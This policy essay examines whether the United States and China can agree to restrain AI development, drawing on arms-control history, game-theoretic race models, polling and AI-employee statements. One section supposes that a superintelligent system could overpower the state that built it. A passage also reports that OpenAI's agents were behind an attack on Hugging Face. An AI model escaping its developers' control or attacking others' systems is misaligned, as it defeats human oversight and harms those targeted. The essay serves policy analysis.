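Rival states that can't read each other's intentions could agree to arm less and inspect each other for cheating. Both sides would save money, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman conclude that often no level of inspection can reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it exposes the inspected state to attack.

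Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who searched Iraq thoroughly enough to rule out banned weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's forces protected him. He had reason to expect the United States to use that information.

A data centre poses the same problem. Suppose two states agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train one model. Keeping the agreement is worth 5 points more to each state than racing, before subtracting the harm from what inspectors learn. A state that cheats gains 4 points if nobody notices. If inspectors notice, the agreement ends and the state loses whatever the agreement was worth to it. The figures in the table are invented, and each row includes the access in the rows above it.

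| What inspectors see | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of exposure | Chance needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of the site | 20% | 0 | 44% |
| The number of chips and the power they use | 60% | 1 | 50% |
| Records of which chips worked together, and for how long | 80% | 3 | 67% |
| The model's weights, code and training data | 95% | 8 | None is enough |

Inspection would work at the two levels between satellite images, which reveal too little about whether a state is complying, and full access, which reveals so much that the state would rather race. But more intrusive inspection has to detect violations more reliably, because a state has less to lose from the collapse of an agreement that exposes its secrets.

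Now suppose the armed forces use the same building. Records of its activity could reveal military operations, and a map of its power and cooling systems would help an enemy disable it. If this adds 3 points to the harm from exposure, counting the chips no longer works, because inspectors would need an 80 percent chance of catching a cheat and counting gives them only 60 percent. Examining the records would do 6 points of harm, which is more than the agreement is worth. No level of inspection is then acceptable to both sides.

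*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests keeping the largest training clusters apart from computers that run military AI. Inspectors could then visit one site without seeing the other. They would still need some assurance that the military site was too small to train a banned model, and satellite images or records of chip sales might provide it. Devices that reported only whether a training run had passed the limit would reveal even less, but each state would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with them or used them to spy.

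In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) extend the argument. They expect arms control to work best when inspectors can easily distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty covering all AI would probably meet neither condition. They are more hopeful about a treaty covering only projects to build superintelligence, because these would need enormous data centres and nothing else in the economy would depend on them yet. However, they concede that such projects would be harder to detect if developers learned to train across many sites or with far fewer chips.

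### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

Nuclear weapons provide some of the best evidence that a treaty can restrain a dangerous technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, many fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s.

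The low number doesn't prove that the treaty worked, because states choose whether to join. Suppose 80 states have little interest in the bomb and each has a 1 percent chance of seeking it, while 20 are more interested and each has a 30 percent chance. If only the first 80 join, non-members will be 30 times as likely as members to seek the bomb, even if the treaty has no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated states' underlying preferences from their records of joining treaties, and adjusted for those preferences when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a treaty record may not reflect a government's secret ambitions. A state might also join for the same reason it gives up the bomb, such as an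 ally's promise to protect it.

The treaty didn't stop every member from seeking nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a weapons programme at undeclared sites, at a time when inspectors normally visited only declared ones. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

An AI treaty could track a scarce ingredient, as nuclear agreements do. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can make, and the most advanced AI needs chips that come from only a few factories. But companies buy these chips in huge numbers for ordinary business, so owning them reveals much less about a state's intentions than owning bomb-grade uranium does. An AI treaty between the United States and China would also have to restrain the countries leading the race, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrains states that were never close to leading the nuclear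 race.

### Cheating on the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, shows what can happen when states make a promise that nobody checks. Its members agreed never to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but they set up no inspections. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products.

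In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments didn't learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

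Members later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk, which are the two parts of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

A secret AI project would be easier to detect than a secret biological weapons programme, because a large data centre is much more conspicuous than a laboratory full of fermenters. But it would be just as hard for outsiders to judge what the facility was being used for. A state could describe a banned training run as commercial research, much as Soviet officials described weapons work as vaccine production.

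### Could winning the race defeat the winner?

A state has less reason to cheat on an agreement to restrain AI development if racing would leave it worse off. Katzke and Futerman try to show that racing would leave the United States worse off, using the assumptions of people who want it to race. They argue only that anyone who accepts these assumptions should oppose a race, and don't defend the assumptions themselves.

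One analysis of whether rival states can agree to restrain AI development assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the system's abilities would have to grow too quickly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The analysis also assumes that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

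These premises make war more likely. A nuclear-armed rival that was losing the race would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, so it might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The leader would find it hard to keep a project of that size secret. If spies could steal the research, the rival might keep up without attacking, but then the leader would gain little by racing. A rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that would require a close race in which neither side had time to spare for safety.

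The leading state would next have to keep control of its system, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that owned it. The rapid progress that made the system decisive would leave its developers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even an obedient system would be dangerous, because the few people who controlled it could overpower the rest of their own country. If the United States raced to build such a system to protect democracy from China, an American official or company might use it to end democracy at home.

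They conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their game, each state gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two, which doesn't fit their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

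That conclusion depends on the low payoff, 2 points, for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman give reasons why racing is dangerous, but they don't calculate the payoff from those reasons. If racing alone were worth 11 points, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Their example shows how a state that fears a catastrophe might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers the resulting Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control, so it builds the system. Inspections that cut the 20 percent to below 10 would reverse the decision, even though the technology would be no more dangerous than before.

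People can also reject the argument by rejecting its first premise. If AI improves gradually, a lead may be useful without being decisive, and a rival has less reason to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman accept this and don't object to the United States seeking a general lead in technology.

### When does self-interest favour a pause?

Edward Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before selfish states chose to pause. Their model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper that has not yet been through peer review, rests on four premises:

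- Two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and each cares only about its own payoff.
- A state gets 1 point if it safely wins the race to superintelligence. If its rival safely wins, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.
- A winner that paused is certain to be safe, while a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.
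- Racing makes a state more likely to win, but luck also plays a part.

The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question.

Suppose the states are equally advanced and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. With the paper's main setting for luck, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time. The formulas then imply that each state races whatever the other does if *C* is below about 1.6, and pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, the race is an assurance game. The table shows a state's expected payoffs when *C* is 5.

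| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **State races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

With these figures, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 20 percent likely to pause too. A smaller winner's advantage would make agreement easier. If *W* were 0.7, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A gap between the states changes the result because it can make the leader willing to pause while giving the laggard a reason to race. Suppose one state has a lead slightly larger than the boost a state gets from racing (0.2 compared with 0.15 in the model's units). The leader would pause whatever its rival did once *C* passed about 1.4, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If *C* were 3,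 the leader would pause and the laggard would race, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

A mutual "moratorium" in this model is a safer route to superintelligence rather than a permanent ban, because a paused state can still win the race. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger. If researchers couldn't make superintelligence safe no matter how long they took, a temporary pause would be worth much less. The states in the model can't punish each other later, although the models by Fudenberg and Koh suggest that being able to do so could make restraint easier.

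### A rival that doubts the danger or wants victory more

Both arguments for restraint assume that the two governments see the danger in roughly the same way. Roussel and colleagues set the same *C* for both states, but their formulas also show what could happen if the states disagreed. Suppose two equally advanced states compete for everything, and one sets *C* at 5 while the other doubts the experts and sets it at 1. The doubting state races whatever its rival does. The worried state would pause if its rival did, but it does slightly better by racing if its rival races, so both race.

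A government may also believe the warnings but value victory more highly. *C* measures how bad a state considers the catastrophe relative to how much it values victory. A state that fears a catastrophe as much as the worried state does, but values victory four times as highly, has a *C* of only 1.25, below the threshold for cooperation.

A ruler's interests may differ from the country's. Katzke and Futerman treat concentrated power as a drawback of winning an AI race because it threatens democracy. A ruler who expects to hold that power may see it as a benefit, and so might an ambitious official in a democracy.

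Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Critics of a pause point to Chinese companies' stated goals. Shortly after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. However, a company's plan is weak evidence of a government's priorities.

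Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite public letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in 2023. This evidence shows that people worry about AI, but not that any government fears a catastrophe several times as much as it wants to win. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump said at a summit in November 2026 that the technology was "almost completely good", though it needed watching, and that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. A leader who talks this way may be bargaining, but he gives rivals little reason to expect restraint.

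### What if the United States slowed down alone?

An agreement matters less if the United States could slow down by itself without losing its lead. A late-2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that it probably could, because Chinese developers depend heavily on following American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already tested, or wait for training data to become cheaper.

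The article estimates that Chinese models are now six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers. The first figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which found an average gap of about seven months between public releases. The real gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

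The second figure starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much of it as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

The 6.5-month estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. It relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, and other researchers' estimates vary a good deal. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is larger, because distillation is only one way to follow. The benefit may also be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

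If the estimate is roughly right, how the United States slows down matters a great deal. Suppose American developers kept working but held each new model back for another six months of testing. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap in capability might hardly change. Theft would weaken this effect, because developers could learn from stolen models before their release.

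Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more, but by less than might be expected. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, and each doubling adds the same amount, then halving American computing power would reduce the lead to just under 10 months, before counting what China gains by following. This simple calculation assumes that past trends continue. It could be badly wrong if AI began to speed up its own development, because a small difference in computing power might then grow into a large difference in capability.

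If the United States halted development completely, Chinese developers would catch up within about 13 months, assuming they kept improving at the pace their own computing power allowed. The estimate therefore supports moderate American regulation, such as longer testing before release, even without a treaty, but it doesn't support a long unilateral pause. For a long pause, the United States would still need China's cooperation.

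The American lead also depends on export controls, which could make cooperation harder. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could easily see the same lead as a threat, another instance of the security dilemma.

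### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks on AI risks in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網).

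Later that month the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither announcement limits what a developer may build.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This modest step would be useful because test methods reveal much less than model weights do, so sharing them avoids most of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. If officials in both countries saw the same alarming results from the same tests, they might also come to agree on how large the danger is.

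Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

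An understanding like this would be very hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, or which operations count as major. To check that a person had really made a decision, inspectors would need to see inside the other side's military command systems, which states are very reluctant to show a rival. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it and still race to build more capable models.

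Trump's position on broader rules is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he spoke against global regulation the same week.

The governments scheduled their next talks for 27 November. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could enforce such duties on its own companies, so neither would have to open a military site to the other. But a duty to test before release wouldn't cover models that developers use only internally, and it wouldn't prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

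Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The incident channel may reveal more about trust than another summit would, because a government that reports an embarrassing accident gives its rival information it could have concealed, as the Soviet Union concealed the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

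## Does talk of a race make one more likely?

What governments say about AI may affect whether they can agree to restrain it. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both the language of a race and an actual race carry risks, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

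For talk of a race to make one more likely, people must first come to see a rival as more threatening. They must then become less willing to accept rules and delays. Finally, the rival must respond by speeding up too.

The effect of talk about a race depends on which game the developers are in. In an assurance game, a developer is careful only if it trusts its rival enough to be careful too. If that takes 50 percent trust, a speech that lowers the developer's trust from 60 to 40 percent is enough to make it cut corners. The same speech would have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, because the developer would cut corners however much it trusted its rival.

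### Do Americans see China as a rival in AI?

Many Americans think the United States is behind China in AI. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many people said China was more advanced as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. Most estimates put American developers several months ahead of Chinese ones. In the same survey, 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22 percent thought it not too important or not important at all.

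Neither the belief nor the concern necessarily comes from talk of a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's broader views of China. If so, talk of an AI race may add little to people's existing belief in a rivalry. But RAND asked about familiarity with products such as ChatGPT, and people can know those products well without having heard much talk of a race.

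### Does a race make people want fewer rules?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a relevant experiment with 2,000 Americans in 2018, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the other participants each read one of three short news articles:

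- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The article that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The other two articles did little to change either answer, so the nationalist argument didn't make people noticeably more eager to race. Many people didn't see the two policies as mutually exclusive. Of those who favoured cooperation,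 29 percent also favoured more military investment. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two answers was −0.05 overall and only −0.12 among people who had read the Musk article.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of race talk, because the control group also read that a race was beginning. If reading this made everyone more willing to spend on military AI, comparing the groups would not reveal it. A direct test would give one group a sentence about a race with China and another a neutral sentence about progress in AI, then ask both about safety rules. It would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference.

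A poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, suggests that such a difference might exist. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent of Americans preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this a 14 percent increase on their first answers, which would be a rise from 19 percent if the group means percentage points. But the same people answered the question before and after considering the threat, so some may have guessed what the pollster was looking for.

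When pollsters make the trade-off explicit, respondents usually prefer caution. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* describes Americans who rated their country's dominance in AI as very important but still preferred multinational or public-private partnerships to manage advanced systems.

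The preference isn't only American. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged regulations with randomly varied features. On average they favoured safety over innovation, and international over national rules. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the result there was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). The experiment did not vary whether people had heard about a race.

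Many Americans were uneasy about the pace of AI before the latest models appeared. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between 49 and 72 percent, but both surveys found few people who wanted AI to develop faster.

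Race talk therefore doesn't seem to have destroyed public support for caution. It could still influence the officials who write the rules.

### Who uses the race as an argument?

Technology companies have often cited China when opposing regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives several examples. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

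Politicians have adopted the argument too. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

These examples show that opponents of regulation expect the argument to work, but they are weaker evidence that it does. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

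People have also used the same story of a race to support opposite policies. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden used it to justify restricting China's access to advanced chips, while Biden's executive order on AI was in force at home. After Trump revoked the order, his adviser David Sacks cited competition from DeepSeek as proof that Trump had been right to do so. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Officials may sometimes choose a policy for other reasons and use the race to defend it.

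Researchers could separate these possibilities by counting race language in American and Chinese policy documents year by year and checking whether it rose before or after rules changed. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) instead reviews what other writers have said. It finds that the story rests largely on treating AI as a matter of national security, and that critics think the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests. A review like this can explain why people tell the story, but it can't measure how much the story changes policy.

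### Does the rival respond?

The evidence is weakest for the claim that one side's talk makes the other speed up. In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, players became more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival did, but they were reacting to moves and couldn't exchange messages.

Transformer reported that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new American AI plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One person's remark doesn't show how common this experience is, but if it is common, American talk of a race could weaken the people most likely to restrain Chinese developers.

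China's published plans show little sign of a state race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), even after years of American warnings about one. Transformer notes that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national attempt would probably require. A secret programme wouldn't appear in these plans, though, and the heads of several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI.

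Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the people promoting the strongest versions of the story are almost all in the West, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

Hostile words don't always prevent cooperation, either. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within months he was leading talks with China on AI risks.

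### Two races against mistaken beliefs

During the Second World War, Allied scientists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. Scientists who urged the United States to act believed that Germany might already be ahead, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* cites this fear as part of why the United States built the bomb. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued with a small reactor programme.

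In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the German threat had disappeared, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The programme continued after the fear that helped to start it had gone, partly because officials now wanted the bomb for the war against Japan.

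The belief in a "missile gap" in the late 1950s began with Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missile production. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of secret spy-plane flights, but John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that no gap existed. Satellite photographs had confirmed this by September.

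Kennedy's government kept building anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles, although McNamara had refused military requests for many more. That year he said the country wouldn't have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up its own force after 1961 and had more long-range missiles than the United States by the early 1970s.

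In both cases, the truth emerged too late to stop the programme, because the factories, budgets and new purposes already existed. A claim that a rival is ahead in AI therefore deserves scrutiny before a government spends heavily in response. The missile gap is better evidence about the effect of talk, since public claims on both sides helped to spread the mistake. The fear of a German bomb grew mostly from private reasoning among scientists, during a war in which each side had good reason to expect the worst of the other. Neither case shows how much would have happened without the mistake.

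### Is the rivalry real, whatever people call it?

Talk of a race may, however, merely describe one that is already under way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the language reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Real rivalry could cause both the talk and the haste, in which case the two would rise together even if the talk had no effect. Gentler words would also leave the reward for winning unchanged, so OpenAI would still worry about Anthropic even if nobody mentioned China.

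The reply is stronger for companies than for states. Leading American developers release competing products within months of each other, while the claim that Beijing is racing Washington to AGI goes beyond what China's plans say. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how talk of a national race casts private firms competing for profit as representatives of their countries. A rule that slows an American company then seems to help China, even if the company's closest rival is another American company that has to obey the same rule.

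Scharre's objection is narrower. He accepts that countries compete over AI, but thinks they spend too little on military AI for "arms race" to be the right term. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), he also argues that the term makes governments fear falling behind, when they should fear that everyone will rush unsafe systems into use.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that developers are hurrying and that they say they are racing, but she questions whether hurrying serves even their own selfish interests. The word "race" suggests that winning is worthwhile, which is misleading if the prize is likely to harm the winner. Developers who accepted her argument would have less reason to rush, even if their rivals did not slow down.

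### How scientists changed the arms debate

Experts can sometimes change what rival governments believe about their interests. Emanuel Adler studied an example in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American scientists and strategists developed the idea that two enemies could both be safer if they limited certain weapons. Adler describes them as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what governments should do about it.

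One of their conclusions was that missile defences could be dangerous. A country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build extra missiles to get through. Members of the network took jobs in Kennedy's government and brought the idea with them. Others explained it to Soviet scientists at meetings between researchers from both sides of the Cold War, such as the Pugwash conferences.

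Soviet leaders took years to change their minds. When Premier Alexei Kosygin met President Johnson in 1967, he still insisted that defensive weapons were morally better than offensive ones. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

Both governments had reasons besides the experts' advice to limit missile defences, which were expensive and might not have worked. Some of the American scientists also held office, and their Soviet colleagues could reach senior officials. A network of AI researchers without that access might have little influence, even if its members all agreed.

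Talk of a race can also make such contacts politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer.

### What employees of AI companies asked for

Employees have tried to influence dangerous technologies before. In July 1945, 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project signed a petition urging President Truman to set moral limits on using the bomb, but the petition didn't reach him before he used it. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

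On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The total passed 1,200 within a day.

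The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing this automation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask anyone to stop or pause. That probably made the statement easier to sign, but it also means a signature doesn't show how much delay someone would accept.

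The idea spread quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading developers to work together on pacing. Eight days later, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing.

The statement's effect is hard to isolate because, a week before it appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development. The attack could have led to the same essays, letters and pauses without any statement from employees. The US–China dialogue announced in September didn't limit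 development, so the signatories did not yet have the tools they had requested.

Joint statements might work by changing what rivals expect of each other. In an earlier letter about military AI, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees said the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). In an assurance game, learning that a rival's senior staff also want to slow down could give a developer enough confidence to hold back.

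Researchers could test this by asking employees at several companies, before and after a joint statement, how likely they think their rivals are to honour a slowdown. If the estimates rose most at companies whose rivals had many signatories, that would suggest the statement had increased trust. Researchers could then look at later release decisions to see whether trust among staff influenced the people who set deadlines.
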